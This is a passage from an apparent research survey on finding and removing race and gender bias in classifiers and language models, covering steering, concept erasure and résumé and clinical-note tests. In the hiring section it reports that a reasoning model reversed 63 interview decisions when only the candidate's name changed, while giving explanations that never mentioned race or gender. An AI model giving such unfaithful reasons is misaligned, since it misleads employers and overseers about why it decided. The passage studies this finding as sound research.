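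Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. Its classifier was trained on the same kind of one-sided data but relied mainly on occupation. Before any edit, it was 86% accurate on occupation and 64% accurate on gender. To see a clear effect, they had to reverse the test and remove occupation instead of gender. The outcome also depended on training settings such as the number of examples per step. An unwanted effect that is strong in one model may therefore be weak in another, so an editor has to measure it before deciding how much to remove.

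### Side effects

A feature is named for the texts that activate it, and that name may not predict how the feature affects the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) provided early evidence of this. The company chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias or politics and varied how much of each feature's direction it added to the activations. Scores on general-knowledge tests stayed mostly intact after small changes but fell sharply after larger ones.

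Even within the safe range, the effects were hard to predict. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration more than a feature for concerns about immigration did. But turning up a feature for neutrality or one for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested, with little loss of ability. In preliminary tests, written instructions to the model were about as precise as changing features.

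Other researchers also found unwanted side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering the small model Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

Newer work has switched features off in a larger model, with mixed success. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a gender or race to names, where the association is real, and to occupations, where it is a stereotype. They also asked it to match occupations with levels of education. They wanted to remove the stereotypes without making the model worse at recognising names.

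They selected features either by their effect on the output or by how closely they correlated with a label such as "female". To measure stereotyping, they calculated how far the model's answers were from an even split between genders or races. For education, they compared the answers with American labour statistics. The table shows some of the results as changes from the unedited model:

| Aim | How they chose the features | Stereotyping | Accuracy on names |
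|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Effect on output | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race | Effect on output | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education | Effect on output | +75.5% | not applicable |
| Education | Correlation | −30.7% | not applicable |

The edit for race worked well on average and had few side effects, but its effect differed by occupation. The model's predictions became more balanced for engineers and developers and less balanced for janitors and carpenters. The edit for gender left most occupations unchanged. The same way of choosing features backfired for education, where the model began to predict "Bachelor's" for almost everything, including jobs for which its predictions had previously varied. Using only the features that both selection methods picked could nearly double the race stereotyping.

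These results also raise a problem for SHIFT. The features with the greatest effect on the output mostly responded to formal language and technical terms, and hardly ever to explicit mentions of race or gender. Someone judging them by reading the texts would have had little reason to switch them off. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model had learned to associate formal language with certain groups, so the features acted as proxies for those groups.

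A correction can also remove too much. *UNMASK* (2026) tested eight methods on a classifier that tells positive film reviews from negative ones. The methods targeted features that looked suspicious but had no effect on the classifier's answers in a causal test. Seven methods changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The eighth, which erases every trace of a concept that a weighted sum could detect, reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2% because it erased information the classifier needed. The experiment used one model and one training run, but it supports testing what a feature does before removing it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also recommends such testing, because in its small artificial network a feature can have the right direction and still fail to become active when the concept is present.

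### A layer of named concepts

SHIFT repairs a network after training, but a developer can instead design the network to be easier to correct. A concept bottleneck model first scores its input on a list of named concepts, then calculates the answer from those scores alone. If the last step is a weighted sum, an editor can delete a concept just as they would delete a term from an additive model.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) converts existing image classifiers into this form. Suppose a classifier learned to recognize dogs mainly from photographs of dogs on beds. The editor can set the weight connecting "bed" to "dog" to zero and rescale the other weights. In ten experiments with misleading concepts like this, such edits achieved almost half the improvement of fine-tuning on images from the test setting. They required no new images, but someone had to know which concept was misleading.

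A short list of concepts may not contain everything the classifier needs. The same paper therefore tested a hybrid version, which adds a second part that uses information outside the named concepts. Editing the hybrid helped less because this second part could still contain information about the deleted concept.

Marks and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck on the biographies of professors and nurses. They compared each biography's activations with those for 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trained a classifier on the 20 similarity scores. Its accuracy on occupation was 83.3% overall and 67.7% for the worst group, well above the original classifier but below SHIFT. Its accuracy on gender was still 60.1%, although none of the keywords was about gender. The activations for a word like "nurse" probably lie partly along a gender direction,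 so similarity to that word can still contain information about gender.

### Removing a concept only during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the directions of labelled concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, according to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026). The idea is that a model can't learn to rely on information that is missing during training. The method doesn't require a special layer.

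A classifier with two features, nursing and female, shows how this works. Both weights start at zero, so the predicted probability that someone is a nurse is 0.5. After each example, training changes a weight by

step size × (correct answer − prediction) × feature value

For a female nurse, both features are 1 and the correct answer is 1. With a step size of 1, the female and nursing weights each rise by 0.5. If the developer sets the female feature to zero during training, its weight changes by 1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0. The developer can then restore the feature after training, and it still won't affect the classifier's predictions. With SHIFT, by contrast, the features have to stay off whenever the classifier is in use.

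This guarantee is exact only for a single weighted sum. A language model with many layers can still learn gender during fine-tuning from correlated features that the developer left in. The forum post on SHIFT describes the results of Casademunt and colleagues as promising and obtained on harder data than the biographies, but still in fairly artificial settings. The closest comparison on the biographies is the last step of SHIFT, which also trains a classifier while the gender features are off. SHIFT reached 93.1% accuracy on occupation, almost ten percentage points above the concept bottleneck, but it required the autoencoders and a person to judge 67 features.

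The method in the 2026 paper finds the direction without labels, from the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. It then blocks the unwanted link during training but leaves the concept in the activations, so the model can still use what it has already learned about the concept where it helps with the task. For example, a hospital's model may need a patient's sex to interpret a blood test, even if it should ignore sex when ranking job applicants.

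## Language models that screen résumés

Amazon had to train its own models to rate résumés. An employer can now give a résumé to a general-purpose language model, ask whether to interview the candidate, and add a sentence telling the model not to discriminate. In the mortgage tests, a sentence like this worked for GPT-4 Turbo but was unreliable for smaller models. Research on hiring has found that such an instruction can work in a simple test but fail in the same model once the prompt includes details about a real company.

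### An instruction that worked in short tests

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer someone a job or grant a visa. Each question described a person in about a paragraph. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 questions for Anthropic's model Claude 2.0. The model was more favourable to women, non-binary people and people who were not white than to a 60-year-old white man. It was less favourable to people over 60.

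The researchers measured these differences in the log-odds of a "yes", then added instructions to the questions. One of the most effective said that discrimination was illegal. Another said that the personal details were there only because of a "technical quirk" and that the model should decide as if it had not seen them. With these instructions, the average difference fell to about 0.15, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of a "yes". The answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instructions had not simply made every answer the same. But Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as résumés might give different results.

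### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran that test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They used three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B). They took 120 real résumés of IT workers, left out nine very long ones, and made copies that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns. The models then decided whether to interview each candidate.

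Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a strongly worded warning from Tamkin and colleagues against favouring or disfavouring any group
- a request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions
- a long statement on fair hiring, which warned that language models may favour one group even with good intentions

When the models received only these instructions and a résumé, the racial gap in interview rates averaged 2 percentage points or less in every model. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, average gaps reached almost 12 points. Every clear gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men.

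The best instruction also differed from model to model. The table shows by how many percentage points the interview rate for Black candidates exceeded the rate for White candidates:

| Model | Legal reminder | Strong warning | Hidden assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
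| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |

The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted Meta's remarks about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour some groups. Similar gaps appeared with text from the software company Palantir for a job in Texas. Tamkin and colleagues had suggested that the pattern in Claude 2.0 might come from training that went too far in countering racism and sexism, but nobody has confirmed this.

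Part of the increase in the gap comes from the scale of measurement. In the simple test, Mistral accepted 86% of White and 88% of Black candidates, which left little room for a gap. With Meta's text, it was much stricter and accepted 34% and 46%. The first two rates differ by about 0.17 in log-odds. At the stricter level, the same difference in log-odds would be a gap of about 4 percentage points. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so the high acceptance rates in the simple test explain only a small part of the increase.

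Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision helped at first. With Meta's text, the average racial gap was close to zero for Gemini, 2.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.9 for GPT-4o. The researchers then told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%, and the gaps rose to 7.4 points for Gemini, 7.8 for Claude and 4.6 for GPT-4o.

### Sixty-three reversed decisions

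An employer may not be able to detect such an effect by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks tested a version of Claude 4 Sonnet that reasons at length before answering. In one setting, it recommended Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but the model's reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

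One résumé described about twenty years of IT work, mostly for the military and government. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview despite the résumé's poor format. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the candidate, citing the format, the government background and the lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one.

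Some of the 63 candidates were probably borderline, and another name from the same group might also have changed the result, so a single reversal is weak evidence of an unwanted effect. The evidence is the difference in rates across all the résumés, which nobody can see from the reasons given for one candidate.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks next tried to remove race and gender from the activations of the four open models. Their method, affine concept editing, needs no sparse autoencoder and nobody to judge thousands of features. It needs only examples from two groups, for which they used the short profiles from Tamkin and colleagues. At each layer, it works as follows:

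1. Run the model on profiles from both groups and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract r₋ from r₊ and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with naturally large values do not dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

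The dot product v·u gives the position of v along the direction. Suppose that activations have two coordinates with equal spread, and that the group averages are (1.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2). Their difference is (2, 0), so u = (1, 0) and b = 0.5. For a candidate whose activation is (2, 3), v·u is 2, and the edit gives:

(2, 3) − (2 − 0.5) × (1, 0) = (0.5, 3)

An activation of (−1, 3) also becomes (0.5, 3). The next layer then receives the same numbers for both candidates. The second coordinate, which might represent experience, is unchanged. Pope and Sydnor's method for credit scores similarly gives every applicant the same neutral value for the trait.

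Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make the candidates equal, but zero can be far from anything the model normally computes. If the group averages along the direction were 40 and 41, for example, zero would be a drastic change compared with the midpoint of 40.5. In early experiments, setting these coordinates to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks apply the edit to every token in every layer, for race and gender together. Editing a single layer might not be enough, because later layers could recompute a candidate's race from other parts of the résumé.

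### What equal averages guarantee

Whether such an edit removes all information about a trait depends on how one tries to read that information. *LEACE* (2023) proves an exact result for linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of the activations. Under the convex error measures normally used in training, they can do no better than a fixed guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every group. With such a measure, replacing each person's prediction with their group's average prediction never increases the average error. If the groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average prediction, so a single guess for everyone does at least as well as the classifier.

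The paper also derives the edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the edit removes at most one direction for a trait with two groups.

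Other traces of gender can remain. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every man, −2 for a third of women and 1 for the other two thirds. Both groups average 0, so the theorem applies. But the square of this coordinate is 0 for men and 1 or 4 for women, which identifies everyone's gender. A neural network's later layers could compute something like a square.

Equal averages may not be enough even for a simple score. If an employer interviews everyone whose coordinate is above 0.5, two thirds of the women and none of the men get interviews. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns average error, while hiring depends on rankings and cut-offs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise notes that a linear score can still help rank people by group when the averages are equal.

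*LEACE* does not guarantee the removal of nonlinear traces. Its researchers suspect that removing all of them would damage other information, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail.

They also tested their method on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. They removed gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and used a classifier to predict occupations from the result. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men and women in the same occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. The theorem allows this because it covers only the averages of all men and all women, so male and female surgeons, for example, can still have different averages.

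The edit by Karvonen and Marks lacks even the linear guarantee. Dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction, so moving activations along it generally leaves some difference between the group averages. The direction also comes from short artificial profiles, and the averages for real résumés may differ. Tests are therefore needed to show that the edit works.

### Results of the correction

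The table shows interview rates with Meta's text, averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the loss in percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 0.5 |
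| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 3.7 |

The racial gap fell below 1 point in all four models. Karvonen and Marks also tested text from General Motors combined with the demand for top candidates, and the average gaps stayed below 2.5 points in every setting.

These averages make the correction look slightly better than it would in use, because an employer would use one instruction, not four. With Gemma-3 12B, the corrected model favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, which partly cancel out in the average. The larger gap is a difference of 12 decisions, with 222 made for each gender, so some of it may be chance.

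The correction also worked when the résumé did not state the candidate's race. The researchers removed the names and added a line about membership in a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. Before the correction, the models favoured the historically Black colleges by up to 7.6 points on average. Afterwards, the largest average gap was 2.2 points, in Gemma-3 12B, which now favoured Georgetown and Emory.

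Correcting the models with a direction based on race in unrelated profiles removed most of the original gap, which suggests that the models were largely reacting to race rather than to other differences between the colleges. Deleting names would not have removed the gap, because the résumés would still have listed the colleges.

The evidence that the edit changed only the bias is less convincing. In Mistral, the edit closed the gap by lowering the interview rate for Black candidates to that for White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both rates above their original levels, and the overall rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, so an employer using the model would interview a quarter more people. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but closing the gap alone would have left the overall rate between 48.3% and 58.6%. Neither the interview rates nor MMLU measures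 whether the model still prefers the stronger of two candidates.

### A correction that failed on a bulleted list

Earlier results were less encouraging. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They gave the models short descriptions of applicants for college places or jobs, with names that suggested a race. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants to college, a gap in the opposite direction from that in the larger models.

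Written instructions made Gemma's decisions worse. The researchers measured inequality with a score that is 0 if applicants with the same qualifications always get the same decision, and 50 if Gemma always accepts applicants of two of the four races and rejects those of the other two. Telling Gemma not to discriminate in hiring raised the score from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it to ignore affirmative action reduced the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone.

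Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find where the model's activations encode race. This method copies part of the model's activations for one applicant into its activations for another. Training adjusts which part is copied so that the model's decision matches the one it would give if the second applicant had the first one's name. In Gemma 2B, copying a part with 500 of the 2,048 dimensions worked best, producing the expected decision up to 85% of the time.

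The researchers then replaced this part with its average over applicants of all races. Inequality fell by 57.5% in admissions and 37.9% in hiring. Deleting the part instead reduced inequality by 80.8% in admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant.

They also tested whether the part they had found in admissions would work elsewhere:

- In hiring decisions, averaging it reduced inequality by 63%.
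- When the admissions prompt listed the same kinds of facts as bullet points, the average acceptance rate fell by 37 points, and Gemma 2B rejected nearly everyone.
- When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit did no better than averaging all the activations in that layer.

It isn't clear why Karvonen and Marks's method carried over so much better. Their models were 6 to 13 times as large as Gemma 2B. They also changed one direction per trait in every layer and at every token, while Nguyen and Tan changed 500 dimensions in one layer at the last token. Neither study varied these choices separately, so a correction needs retesting whenever the prompt changes, as do the instructions in the mortgage tests.

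### Japanese résumés and anonymous candidates

Names still affect how newer models score résumés. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender reduced the difference by only 0.023 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant.

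Replacing the name with a neutral placeholder removed almost all of the difference, as expected, because the male and female versions of a résumé then contained exactly the same text. The test shows that the names had caused the difference, but it can't show whether the models would infer gender from the rest of a real woman's résumé. The placeholder also caused GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the anonymous résumés.

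In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral, anonymous résumés from Singapore into 4,000 versions whose languages, hobbies and volunteer work suggested one of four ethnicities and either gender. Models could often infer the candidate's group and favoured résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for explanations sometimes seemed to increase the differences. Removing names may therefore replace an effect that favours women with one that disadvantages them.

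### The wording of the job advertisement

An employer can also unintentionally change a model's decisions through the wording of a job advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small open models rate how well jobs suited candidates, from 1 to 10. Some advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and others "collaborative" and "supportive". Women scored 6.72 with the first kind and 7.53 with the second. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not statistically significant.

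The two kinds of advertisement were also for different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator. But most of the difference for women remained when the researchers hid the job titles, and it was no longer significant when they showed only the titles. The descriptions were still about different jobs, however, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference.

For race, the researchers wrote two advertisements for each of 20 jobs. One stressed equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The average scores were:

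| Candidate | Equal opportunity | Cultural fit |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |

White candidates had the lowest score with both kinds of advertisement, so the second kind mostly removed an advantage the other groups had with the first. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the drop from the first column to the second as a penalty for candidates who are not White, which is also a reasonable reading because those candidates' scores fell most.

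A paired test with one advertisement is a poor guide to how the model will score candidates with another. An employer who tested only the advertisement about cultural fit would find Black and White candidates 0.09 points apart and might conclude that the model was fair. With the other advertisement, the same model could favour Black candidates by more than a point.

### Who can use the correction

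Only someone who runs the model can edit its activations, so Karvonen and Marks corrected just the four open models. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that an employer who pays to use GPT-4o or Claude is mainly limited to writing instructions and removing names, and both have the weaknesses described above. The developer could apply the correction for its customers, but an employer would then have to rely on the developer's tests or run its own.

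Someone who does have access still has to choose which traits to correct. Karvonen and Marks tested only race (Black and White candidates) and gender (men and women), not age, disability or pregnancy. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias can make others worse. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), which removed a gender direction from models that make recommendations, warns that doing so may only move the sensitivity to gender elsewhere.

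### What paired tests leave out

Paired tests check only the decisions that the tester asks for. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, whether they would hire a candidate and how much they would pay. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most suggested lower pay for women. Across all industries, the pay difference was less than 3 cents on the dollar. Neither asking for reasons nor appealing to company values of diversity and inclusion consistently reduced the bias. A correction tested only on interview decisions might leave the pay difference unchanged.

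A model can also make equal decisions across groups despite internal differences. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. But moving the activations along a direction associated with expertise noticeably changed whom the models hired, and the researchers conclude that tests of behaviour often underestimate the distinctions inside a model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) similarly tests credit decisions by adding the average difference between groups to the activations and counting how many decisions change. Such differences may have no effect in one prompt and a large effect in another, which would fit the gaps that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added company details.

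Most importantly, a paired test compares two copies of one résumé, while real applicants have different résumés. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model interviews 50% of candidates with continuous careers and 20% of those with a career break, whatever their gender. If 10% of the men and 30% of the women have had a break, the rates are:

Men: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%

Women: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%

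The paired test finds no gap, because changing the name on a résumé never changes the decision. Removing a gender direction might not help either, since the model is reacting to the career break itself. Whether the employer should correct this effect depends partly on whether people who have taken a break do the job less well. The studies had no record of how the candidates later performed, so we can't tell from these tests whether that is true or whether a corrected model chooses better employees.

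## Race in clinical notes and chest X-rays

Doctors' notes seldom state a patient's race. Only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries studied in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) mentioned it. Language models can still pick up some information about race from the rest of a note, and other neural networks can infer it from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. Deleting an input therefore helps little, so researchers have tried to correct the models internally, with mixed results.

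### A feature for race that also responded to cocaine

Ahsan and Wallace studied two of Google's open language models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion weights. They used existing sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations of a middle layer as about 16,000 features. They recorded each feature's highest value in each discharge summary, then trained a logistic regression to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or white. In both models, the feature with the largest regression weight responded to the words "African American". That feature alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

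The same feature responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a similar feature.

Finding such associations requires interpreting the features using medical text. The published label of one Gemma feature was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new descriptions based on clinical notes.

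### Raising the predicted risk of belligerence

The researchers tested whether the race feature affected the models' answers by turning it up while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. For each summary, they asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

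The models had to state the patient's race and then explain their answer. With the feature turned up, the smaller model always described the patient as Black, and the larger one did so 78% of the time. Yet none of the explanations mentioned race. In one case, the smaller model switched from "No" to "Yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasons for accepting or rejecting job candidates also left out race.

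Ahsan and Wallace's claim that this experiment changed only the patient's race is doubtful. The feature also responds to mentions of cocaine and prison, so turning it up may have made the patient resemble a drug user or former prisoner. The comparison with white patients is also uneven because it used a feature from a later layer. In the middle layer, the researchers found only features that responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

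### Invented patients and clinical questions

The researchers then tested whether switching the feature off could correct the models. They asked for short stories about invented patients with a given condition, including the patient's race, and collected 500 per condition. For comparison, they left the feature on and added an instruction to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes. The table shows the share of stories about Black patients:

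| Condition | Model | Unchanged | Instruction | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off one feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better, but two of these conditions are more common among Black women, so it is unclear how low the share should be.

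The researchers then tested the models on five tasks closer to medical practice. In three, the models read real notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, high blood pressure in pregnancy or fibroids. The researchers inserted the patient's race to make a Black and a white version of each note. The other two tasks, one per model, used 100 written scenarios about patients who should all receive pain medication.

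The researchers measured each answer as the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The gap in the table is the average log-odds for Black patients minus the average for white patients. The last column shows how much the answers changed when the researchers switched off every feature they had identified as racial or ethnic (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one).

| Task | Model | Gap before | Change in log-odds |
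|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

A gap of 0.51 is the difference between a 50% and a 62% chance of a "Yes". For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

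Switching off the features barely narrowed the gap between the model's answers to the two versions of a note. The gap fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and stayed the same in the other three tasks. Switching off the features in five layers instead of one did not help. The small change in the average answer would not by itself mean the correction failed, because an ideal correction could close the gap while barely changing the average.

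An instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model shifted towards answering "Yes" for white patients.

### Race entangled with clinical content

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a simple task, such as inventing a patient, relies on a few features for race, whereas in a long note race is dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. Someone editing the model would then have to switch off medical features too, which could make the model worse at medicine. Reading the features would also be much less useful, because the person would have to work out whether a feature that seemed to represent an illness actually represented race.

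Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs alone.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, though. In the tasks with real notes, the two versions differed only in the inserted race, so the whole gap came from those words, and deleting them would have closed it. The words may activate features for conditions such as fibroids, and the researchers left those features on. But the autoencoder may also have missed part of the model's response to the words, or other layers may have processed them separately. Entanglement is a bigger obstacle in ordinary notes, which usually contain no such words to delete.

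Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that information about race was spread across many neurons in three other models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Some neurons corresponded to the names of groups, others to countries, languages or surnames. They gave the models sentences from clinical notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country, and asked for the patient's race. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

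Reversing the effect of neurons linked to explicit words such as "Asian" corrected about 80% of these errors, more than reversing the effect of neurons linked to countries and languages. The models had only three races to choose from and the edit pushed them away from one, which makes the 80% less impressive. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the edit would change a diagnosis or a treatment.

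### Instructions and internal changes compared

In the résumé tests by Karvonen and Marks, the internal correction worked when instructions did not. The clinical questions gave the opposite result, which several differences between the studies could explain.

The methods removed different amounts of information. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, along a direction that can include differences nobody has named. Ahsan and Wallace set a handful of named features to zero in one layer, or at most five, so any part of the race signal outside those features remained.

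The clinical test was also easier because each prompt contained only a case, a question and one sentence about race. Instructions worked in the hiring study too, until the researchers added details about a company. The clinical prompts didn't include similar details, such as a hospital's policies or a description of its patients, and the instruction might fail if they did.

The résumé models were also larger, with 12 to 27 billion weights against 2 and 9 billion here. But size can't be the whole explanation, because an internal change also worked better than an instruction in Nguyen and Tan's hiring test of the even older Gemma 2B.

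Evidence from outside medicine and hiring also favours internal changes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines a bias towards continuing African American English text in standard English. In six models, shifting the activations reduced every measure of this bias more than prompting did. However, much of the bias remained, and one measure fell by only 7 to 21%.

| Study | Task | Internal change | More effective |
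|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interviews, with company details | Midpoint in every layer | Internal change |
| Nguyen and Tan | Hiring, from short profiles | Average of part of one layer | Internal change |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Continuing a text | Shifted activations | Internal change |
| Ahsan and Wallace | Inventing patients | One feature off | Internal change |
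| Ahsan and Wallace | Clinical questions | Seven or nine features off | Instruction |

The one failure in the table comes from a narrow kind of edit, so it is weak evidence that race can't be removed from a clinical model. A better test would be to move the activations to a midpoint on the same notes, with and without realistic details about a hospital.

### Correcting one note at a time

A correction can narrow the gap without improving the answers, and in medicine it does harm when it turns a right diagnosis into a wrong one. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) counted both the errors that a correction fixed and the right answers that it made wrong. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and changed only the word for the patient's gender. The answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for high blood pressure.

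Their method decides separately for each note whether to intervene. It applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would favour if it stopped there. It then compares the early preference with the final one:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method pushes the model further towards that answer.
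- If both favour "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes the model towards "No".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

The size of the push depends on the early preference e:

new margin = final margin + 2αe

The margin is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". α sets the strength, and e changes sign when the method pushes against the early preference. Suppose the early margin is 2, the final margin is 1.5 and α is 0.5. The preference has weakened, so the method pushes against it. The new margin is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the answer changes to "No".

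The new method corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the right answers wrong, a net gain of 201 right answers. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings corrected 12.9% of the errors and made 2.8% of the right answers wrong. This was a net loss of 126 right answers, because right answers were far more common than errors. On a smaller set, two methods that shift the activations gained 3 and 19 right answers, while the new method gained 146.

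Ahsan and Wallace measured how much their instruction narrowed the gap, but not whether the answers became more accurate. The loss of 126 answers shows why both measurements matter, although the two studies used different instructions and models.

The new method needs no list of unwanted effects, but it removed only a small part of the effect of gender. Across the 16 diseases, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, though it rose for two of them. The method did better when Llama judged drug use from social histories. Before the correction, removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of these answers, and afterward it changed 16.8%. Sakib and colleagues did not test race.

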